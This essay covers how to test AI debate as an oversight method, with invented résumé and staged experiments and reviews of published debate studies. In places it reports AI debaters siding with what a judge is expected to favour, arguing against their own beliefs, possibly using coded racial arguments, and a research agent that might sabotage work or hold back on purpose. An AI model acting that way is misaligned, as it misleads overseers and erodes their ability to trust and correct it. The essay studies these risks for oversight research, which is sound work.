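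Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and beliefs of the human judges and told it to judge as those people. After debates, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona it was right 69.8% of the time, and the people themselves were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o's verdicts after debates matched those of the people only 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without. By comparison, two judges with accuracies of 77% and 70% whose mistakes were unrelated would agree about 61% of the time. It is unclear why the personas made the model more accurate, but they did not make it a good substitute for a biased person.

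Rahman and colleagues used only AI judges for claims about climate change. Of these claims, 146 were true and 37 were false, so a judge that called every claim true would score about 80%.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

Even when a value question has no answer key, an experimenter may know that some feature should not affect the verdict. In the résumé experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, that feature was the applicant's name, which Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned at random. They answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Applicants with white names got one callback for about every 10 résumés, and those with African American names got one for about every 15, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*.

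Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to such a decision. In an invented example, an experimenter makes two copies of each of 200 résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. An AI judge reads every copy in a separate session and decides whether to invite that applicant, once without a debate and once with one.

| For each pair, the judge invites | Without debate | With debate |
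|---|---|---|
| Both applicants | 22 | 28 |
| Only the one with the white name | 18 | 8 |
| Only the one with the African American name | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 156 | 160 |

Without debate, the judge invites 40 of the 200 applicants with white names (20%) and 26 of the 200 with African American names (13%), a difference of 7 points. With debate, the judge invites 36 (18%) and 32 (16%), which reduces the difference by 5 points, to 2. If we treat the two arms as independent, this reduction has a standard error of about 2.9 points and is not significant (p ≈ 0.08). The experimenter would need about 520 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

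She should also report how many pairs received different verdicts, which is 22 without debate and 12 with it. A judge who favours white names for some jobs and African American names for others might show no difference on average, but this count would still include those pairs. Some verdicts will differ because of randomness in the judge, which she can estimate by submitting the same résumé twice.

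A judge that rejects everyone is useless but passes the test perfectly, because all 200 pairs fall into the last row, the difference is zero, and no pair receives different verdicts. A debate that merely halved both invitation rates would also halve the difference between them, which could look like progress. The experimenter therefore has to publish the invitation rates too.

She can also add pairs that should receive different verdicts. If a job requires a driving licence, she can submit one copy of a résumé with a licence and one without. A judge who rejects everyone would then fail. The test should include both strong and weak résumés, because Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better résumé raised the callback rate more for applicants with white names. But even a judge who passes all of these tests might choose badly between two applicants with different strengths.

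Changing only the applicant's name in a debate transcript tests the judge, while running a new debate for each name also tests whether the debaters argue differently about the two applicants. Irving and Askell hope that an argument based on a name would look obviously racist and put off at least some judges. But they warn that AI systems might learn to express policy arguments in coded racial language. For instance, a debater could object to the applicant's neighbourhood without mentioning the name. Unlike the employers, people who judge such debates know they are in an experiment, so they may take more care to appear fair.

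### Gambles and rewordings

Choices between gambles are easier to produce in large numbers. Irving and Askell point to work by Erev and colleagues, who described gambles with 11 variables. A program can generate new cases from these variables, which are enough to reproduce 14 known biases. But as with the earlier $2 gamble, a short calculation may end the debate. The calculation also doesn't show that everyone should take the gamble, because a person who prefers the certain $2 may simply dislike risk.

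Pairs of choices provide a better test. Many people prefer $3 for certain to an 80% chance of $4, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4 to a 25% chance of $3. Let *u*(*x*) be the value a person places on winning *x* dollars, with *u*(0) = 0, and suppose she maximises the expected value of *u*. Her first choice then means that

*u*(3) > 0.8 *u*(4)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 *u*(3) > 0.2 *u*(4)

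so she should also prefer the 25% chance of $3. The two choices conflict whatever her attitude to risk, as long as she maximises expected value in this sense. Some decision theorists reject that requirement and see nothing wrong with making both choices. Even if we accept it, the test doesn't show which choice she should change, and a judge who always goes for the larger prize passes.

An experimenter can test moral judgements for consistency by rewording the question. If a judge says that a doctor should break a patient's confidence to protect someone else, but reverses the verdict when the same case is reworded, at least one verdict is wrong. A consistent judge may still be wrong both times. The rewording has to preserve everything that matters morally. "Breaking a confidence" and "warning someone in danger" can describe the same act, but each leaves out a consideration that the other mentions.

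*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* put 300 moral and opinion questions to four AI models and reworded them to check whether the models' positions were stable. It dropped the 155 questions on which at least one model changed its position. This was reasonable because the experiment needed debaters with stable beliefs, but the remaining 145 questions are probably clearer and less contested than the original set.

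### Longer deliberation and panels

The verdict that people reach after thinking for much longer could also substitute for an answer key. An experimenter could have one group read a short debate and another discuss the same question for several days, then compare their conclusions. The extra time addresses only one of the limitations that reflective equilibrium is supposed to remove. If the two groups agree, debate may have helped people reach the same conclusion with less reflection. But members of the discussion group could have agreed with each other because a confident speaker wore the others down.

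Panels of judges have a similar problem. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote of independent judges is more reliable than a single judge if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is wrong more than half the time. A majority of 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Judges on the two panels agree with each other equally often, so their agreement is not evidence of which panel is more reliable. Discussion can make matters worse. In panels of similar AI judges, Carro and colleagues found that a minority with the right answer gave way more often than one with the wrong answer.

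For some questions, a particular community's opinion determines the correct answer. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Irving and Askell suggest that asking earlier participants how much the second player should return could determine the correct answer for their community, but asking how much most players do return would not. An experimenter can use the participants' reply as an answer key, though other communities may reply differently. Testing a debate against this key would show whether it leads outsiders to understand a local norm, but not whether the norm is good.

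### Debates in which neither side is correct

Most of the 145 remaining questions in the experiment on AI debaters' beliefs were moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise if doing so means breaking the law. The experimenters could study lying without an answer key because they defined lying as arguing for a position the debater itself rejects. They took a model's most frequent answer in five attempts as its belief. The four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

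The experimenters measured which side a debater chose, how often it won, and how good its arguments were, instead of measuring accuracy. They also counted how often the judge favoured the same position when they repeated the debate with other debaters or another order of arguments.

Before some debates, the experimenters told a model that the judge was a person whose outlook conflicted with the model's own belief, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side this person would favour, but rarely changed sides without such a description. The description was false, since they had told the actual judge to be objective. The result suggests that a debater who can choose its side may choose the one it expects the judge to favour, which matters for open consultancy and open debate on moral questions.

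All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that contradicted the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which of these measures, if either, better reflects debating quality.

The experimenters interpret the higher win rates as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' moral views, which is plausible for models with similar training. It favoured the same position in 78% of repeated consultancies and about 85% of repeated debates. If these figures are the average share of the more common verdict, coin tosses would produce about 64% in the consultancies and 58% to 61% in the debates. The experimenters suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial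 part, though one side may also have had the better case on many questions. Asking the judge for its view before each debate would have shown how often it already agreed with the winning side, but not whether that side was right.

The questions also differed in kind. One asked whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, which is largely a prediction about what such systems will do. Later events may provide evidence about that question, but not about a conflict between keeping promises and obeying the law. An experimenter who groups such questions under "subjective" gives up some of the evidence she could have used.

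### Testing moral questions early

One reason to test debate on moral questions early is that people would eventually rely on it for such questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists subjective value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, although its experiments use mathematics because the answers are verifiable. Irving and Askell add that some human weaknesses may only appear in realistic discussions of values. For example, a judge who follows a proof patiently may stop listening when a debater attacks his religion, and experiments that use only mathematics problems would not reveal this.

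The objection to using these questions is that they have no answer key, so an experimenter cannot tell whether a judge has learned something or been tricked. Manipulative rhetoric shifted the verdicts of people who read debates about detective stories, and the experimenters could identify its harmful effects only because they knew the culprits. In a moral debate, the same shift might look like a change of mind for good reasons. Higher confidence or more agreement among judges would not rule out manipulation, since successful manipulation could produce both.

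This objection rules out early claims of success, but not early tests. If debate makes a judge more likely to reject an applicant because of her name, the experimenter has found a fault without having to know who should be hired. If debate makes the judge less likely to do so, the experimenter has learned only that the judge makes this particular mistake less often. Irving and Askell think a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one. Tests with partial constraints are worth running early, as long as the experimenter decides beforehand which results would count against debate and does not treat a pass as evidence that debate's moral verdicts are right.

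## Moving from synthetic to realistic tasks in stages

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends starting with artificial tasks, because correct answers are easiest to obtain for them, and moving to realistic tasks over time. In 2019, Irving and Askell planned to do this with people in all three roles, because machines could not yet argue in natural language. They compared using people this way to "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a person secretly plays the part of a computer, except that their participants would know people were standing in for machines.

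That reason for using human debaters no longer applies, since language models now debate well enough to help human judges. A team might still hire a few skilled people to check whether its AI debaters lie as skillfully as people do. The case for human judges has held up better. Irving and Askell expected algorithms to change and people to stay the same, so a finding about how people judge arguments should still apply after the debating models are replaced, while a finding about an AI judge may be out of date when the next model appears.

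### A plan in six stages

Suppose a team wants debate to help a reader decide whether a medical research report supports its main conclusion. The team starts with the pixel-counting game and then moves to reports. In stages 2 to 5, half the reports contain an error that undermines the conclusion. One debater says there is one, the other denies it, and the judge decides.

| Stage | Task | Source of truth | Gap | Go on if | Go back if |
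|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the bright pixels in an image | Construction | Only the debaters see the image | The honest side beats the best liar that a search program can find | A liar wins |
| 2 | Find a planted error in an invented report | Construction | Only the debaters see the report | Debates help more than the debaters' quotations alone | Quotations alone help as much |
| 3 | The same | Construction | Everyone sees the report, but the debaters know more statistics | Debate beats direct answering and open consultancy | The critic finds no more errors than the judge does alone |
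| 4 | Find a planted error in a published report | Construction | As in stage 3 | The gain remains, and judges reject no more sound reports than before | The critic wins by attacking sound reports |
| 5 | Find an original error in a published report | Specialists' notes, which nobody in the debate sees | As in stage 3 | Judges catch original errors about as often as planted ones | Judges catch only the planted ones |
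| 6 | Predict whether a new report's finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the study | Later outcome | As in stage 3 | Debate improves the predictions | Judges become more confident but no more accurate |

The result also suggests what to fix. If quotations alone are enough at stage 2, the team needs errors that no single quotation can reveal. If the critic wins by attacking sound reports at stage 4, the team can return to the invented reports and try a word limit or a rebuttal there. A failure at stage 5 means the planted errors were too easy, and the team can model new ones on the errors that judges missed.

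If debate works at every stage and each experiment has an 80% chance of showing it, the team will pass all six stages at the first attempt only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). With a 95% chance at each stage, this rises to 74%, but each arm then needs about 585 judgments instead of 353 to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%.

Going back to revise the rules creates the opposite risk, that a useless version passes by chance. If debate adds nothing and each version has a 2.5% chance of passing, a team that tries ten independent versions has a 22% chance that at least one passes. The team should develop the rules on one set of questions and save another set for a single final test.

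### Why only one thing should change

From stage 2 on, each step in the plan mainly changes the gap, the source of truth or the resemblance to real use. Suppose an impatient team goes straight from invented reports that the judge cannot see to published reports that everyone can see. The gain from debate falls from 15 points to zero. At least three explanations fit, with these gains in points:

| Reports | If the gap is responsible | If realism is responsible | If only the combination fails |
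|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, hidden | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Invented, shown | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Published, hidden | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Published, shown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team has run only the experiments in the first and last rows, which are the same in every column. If the gap is responsible, the team needs stronger debaters or better rules for a judge who can read the report. If realism is responsible, the invented reports were probably too simple.

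Changing one thing at a time does not solve this completely. A team that follows the plan might find that the gain survives when the judge can see the invented reports but vanishes when published reports replace them. The team would attribute the loss to realism, but debate might still work on published reports that the judge cannot see. The plan skips that combination, so it is worth testing after a failure.

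After conversations with a language model produced no clear benefit in their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues changed several things for the second. They recruited more committed people, gave them more time, let them do research online and replaced the conversation with a fixed answer from the model. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, and half of them also received questions written by the model to guide their research. This guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. Changing so much at once was a sensible way to look for any benefit, but if the second experiment had succeeded, it would have been hard to say which change made the difference.

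### Keeping an answer key in realistic work

From stage 4 on, the documents are real, so the experimenter has to get the key from somewhere else. There are at least four ways to do this.

A researcher can plant errors in realistic tasks. In a real program, she might change "less than or equal to" to "less than", so that the program silently drops the last day of every month. In a trial report, she might move a few patients from one group to the other. Because she knows exactly where the error is, she can check whether the critic found it or won with a false accusation.

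Planted errors may be easier to find than accidental ones. Planting an error can leave a trace, such as a total that no longer matches a table elsewhere, and a model that saw the original document in training may notice the change. The documents assumed to be sound may also contain errors, so a critic who truthfully reports one can seem to be lying.

Suppose the debates expose 40 of 50 planted errors, along with 12 original errors that specialists confirm. If original errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the debates exposed 80% of them, so the documents contained about 15, of which about three remain. If original errors are only half as easy to find, the debates exposed 40% of them, so the documents contained about 30, of which about 18 remain. The first calculation is standard practice in software testing, but it underestimates the number of remaining errors whenever the planted ones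 are easier to find.

Another source is annotations that experts have already made, such as reviewers' notes on a manuscript. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues describe a cheap version that uses the labels of an existing test set and needs no experts during the experiment. However, public labels may have been in the models' training data, and a critic gets no credit for finding an error that the experts missed. Specialists should therefore check claims about errors missing from the annotations afterwards, without knowing how the judge decided.

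Answers to forecasting questions can't leak, because nobody knows them during the debate. But Irving and Askell point out that much of the difficulty in forecasting research lay in collecting enough good questions. The experimenter also has to wait for the outcomes, and luck can hide a real improvement. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a debate moves the judge's estimate from 60% to 70%. The judge's Brier score improves by 0.07 if the event happens and gets worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. The average improvement is only 0.01, so an experimenter would need about 660 independent questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Questions about the same election or the same drug are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

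Finally, people can debate an open problem and wait for someone to solve it. This is very close to the intended use of debate, but the experimenter cannot choose which problems get solved. Problems solved within a year are probably easier than the rest and come from busier fields. Their answers may also be unbalanced. If mathematicians prove conjectures more often than they refute them, for instance, a judge who always says "true" does well. A laboratory that has finished an experiment but not yet published it could supply questions without the wait. Such questions will be few, and the laboratory must keep the result from everyone involved in the debates.

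### What an early failure or success is worth

The plan assumes that results at one stage are evidence about results at the next. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment make this argument about failures. They start with tasks whose answers they can check because, if debate training brings no improvement there, it "almost certainly won't" bring any on fuzzier tasks. A judge who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones about a program seems unlikely to do so for a research strategy, where he has less to check.

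The strength of this argument depends on how often a method that eventually works would pass the early test. Suppose we give a method an even chance of working on realistic tasks, and methods that don't work pass the early test 30% of the time. If methods that do work pass it 95% of the time, failing the test lowers a method's chance of working from 50% to about 7%. But if weak debaters reduce that pass rate to 60%, failing lowers the chance only to about 36%.

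The first hidden-story experiments found no benefit from debate, but later ones with other designs did. The same happened with tasks on which the judge sees everything. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called it a little disappointing that debate had not helped on such tasks. He thought that models were not yet very good at judging or debating, and that debate would need as much investment as developers already put into training on human feedback. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still summarised the evidence as showing little benefit when debaters have no extra knowledge. In 2026, experiments on code, puzzles and mathematics found gains without hiding anything from the judge, so giving up in 2024 would have been premature. The tasks had changed along with the models, so weak debaters may not have been the only reason for the earlier failures.

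When a stage fails, a team can run experiments to narrow down the cause. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes one in which the researchers used the true answers to train a critic on a fixed set of solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Evidently it could learn to recognise errors but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy. If the critic had also failed at classification, the obvious remedy would have been a stronger model.

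Early successes can also mislead, because they may depend on the artificial gap. In Bowman and colleagues' original experiment, people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone, both on difficult factual exam questions and on difficult questions about long stories. According to Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis, people may simply have copied the model on the exam questions whenever they didn't know the answer. On the story questions, people had five minutes, which was too little time to read the text, and the reanalysis found no sign that they used this strategy. The two successes probably had different causes, so the second does not confirm the first or show that the result carries over from one task to another.

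The researchers who trained debaters at Google DeepMind say the most critical open question is whether their results transfer to domains without verifiable answers. A judge can often check a disputed step in mathematics, but he may have much more trouble telling a sound argument from one that flatters him on a question of judgement.

### Comparisons and judging skill

Irving and Askell suggest the more modest goal of comparing forms of debate. An experiment may be unable to show that a form of debate will lead to the truth with advanced AI systems, but it might show that one is reliably better than another. They think such a comparison is more likely to hold in the future.

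The evidence that rankings carry over from one stage to the next is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine of their tasks, so that comparison seems to carry over well. Other rankings have changed with the task or the judge. Whether debate beat direct answering depended on the judge. A rebuttal helped with programs and puzzles in the Arcadia experiments but hurt with formal proofs, and at DeepMind it helped only when the judge was weak. A team therefore has reason to expect a ranking to hold at the next stage only if it has already held across several tasks and judges.

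Whether judging skill carries over between tasks is a separate question. Irving and Askell think it must if people are to trust debate on questions with no other source of truth. They distinguish this skill from knowledge, since someone who knows nothing about surgery may still notice that a debater has avoided a question. Research on forecasting gives some reason to hope that the skill carries over. In the Good Judgment Project, some amateurs stayed more accurate than their peers for years, and a short training in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later. But forecasters gather their own evidence, and nobody is trying to deceive them as a dishonest debater would.

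An experimenter could test this by giving the same judges debates on several subjects they know little about and checking whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. With only 20 verdicts per judge on each subject, the experimenter could easily conclude that the skill does not carry over when it does. Suppose judges' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points. A score based on 20 verdicts has a random error of about 10 points, so even if the skill carried over perfectly, scores on two subjects would correlate at only about 0.38. With 100 verdicts per subject, the correlation would be about 0.75.

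### Choosing the difficulty and the gap

At each stage, the team also has to decide how difficult the questions should be. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind write that they expect debate to be most useful where a problem has a large and complex space of possible answers that the debaters can explore step by step. Debate adds nothing if the task is so simple that ordinary training on human ratings already solves it well, and training with debate never gets started if the task is too complex for current systems.

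Another reason for caution about early failures is that an easily checked task may be too simple to need debate. The suitable range of difficulty changes as models improve, so a team should run a small pilot before each stage instead of relying on difficulty ratings from the year before.

Shah and colleagues also see the same problems with both kinds of gap, and add that a weaker model may reason so badly about the arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise. They suggest next having human experts judge debates about difficult programming problems or the accuracy of factual claims. Later, scientists might judge debates about the best design for capturing carbon dioxide. Unlike programs, which can be tested, and factual claims, which can be checked against sources, a new carbon capture design can't be verified until someone builds it.

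They also mention a 2024 experiment by Rein in which language models debated about code before judges who could not program. The results were mostly negative, but it is hard to tell what went wrong because the experiment combined lay judges, technical material and trained debaters.

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tries to estimate what happens as the gap between a weaker overseer and a stronger system grows. The model treats oversight as a game between the two and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to take about 91% of the points from their games. Engels assumes that skill at an oversight game rises linearly with general ability, except for a flat stretch at each end. On the lower stretch a player is too weak to play the game properly, and on the upper one more ability no longer helps.

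Engels then considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes trusted and oversees the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. These figures are the chance that the whole process succeeds, so the one for debate is not comparable to the 50% that a judge gets by guessing between two answers. Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would give 51%. The rates fall further when the systems are stronger.

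Debate does much better than the other games, but the exact figure depends on the straight line continuing beyond the models Engels measured. Measurements on the sloping part cannot show where the flat part begins. A single number for general ability may also be too crude, since the gap in solving ability did not explain which pairs of models gained from debate in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A team can still use the idea by testing weaker and stronger debaters with the same judge at each stage. If the gain shrinks as the debaters improve, the team should find out why before moving on.

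### What a safety case would need

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system should be safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent would work in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on tasks that take a person a week or two, and return a research paper. Developers would train the agent through debate and keep training it during use.

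The argument requires showing that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means being right most of the time, that the agent's error rate stays low during use, and that the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind. Several of the missing pieces are experiments that a staged programme could run.

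Experimenters can use trial debates to measure the judges' systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over a long training run, but an agent can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make every time. In mathematics, experimenters can compare verdicts with known answers. Buhl and colleagues warn that the result may not generalise to questions without verifiable answers, where experimenters can only check that verdicts look reasonable and don't follow known biases. They also don't know how low the error rate has to be. If judges make no mistakes in 300 trial debates, we can be 95% confident that their error rate on such questions is below about 1%. This estimate holds only if the trial questions are a random sample of the questions the agent will face, which mathematics problems are not. The safety case leaves out questions that involve value judgements, partly because people are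 likely to have fewer systematic biases about technical research.

Experiments also have to show that training has gone far enough, ideally to the point where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. The DeepMind researchers partly tested this by having each debater play against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The debaters seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through the run. But a debater may stop improving because it never tries a strategy that would win, and Buhl and colleagues worry that a model could avoid such strategies on purpose. They suggest stopping one debater's training and training its opponent further. If the first debater doesn't start to lose, it probably wasn't holding back.

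Most earlier experiments used hidden stories and short debates, so they can't show whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice, or whether honest arguments survive small errors in the debaters' estimates. Some good research decisions may rest on experience that nobody can put into a step-by-step argument. At stages 5 and 6, the team could ask specialists to mark the questions they answered by instinct, then check whether debate does worse on those.

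The last claim depends on how errors are distributed as well as how common they are. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and it takes 30 bad actions to sabotage the research. If errors are independent, a run contains 10 bad actions on average, and fewer than one run in a million reaches 30. If the agent saves its errors for particular runs, it can reach 30 in one run out of three with the same 1% error rate.
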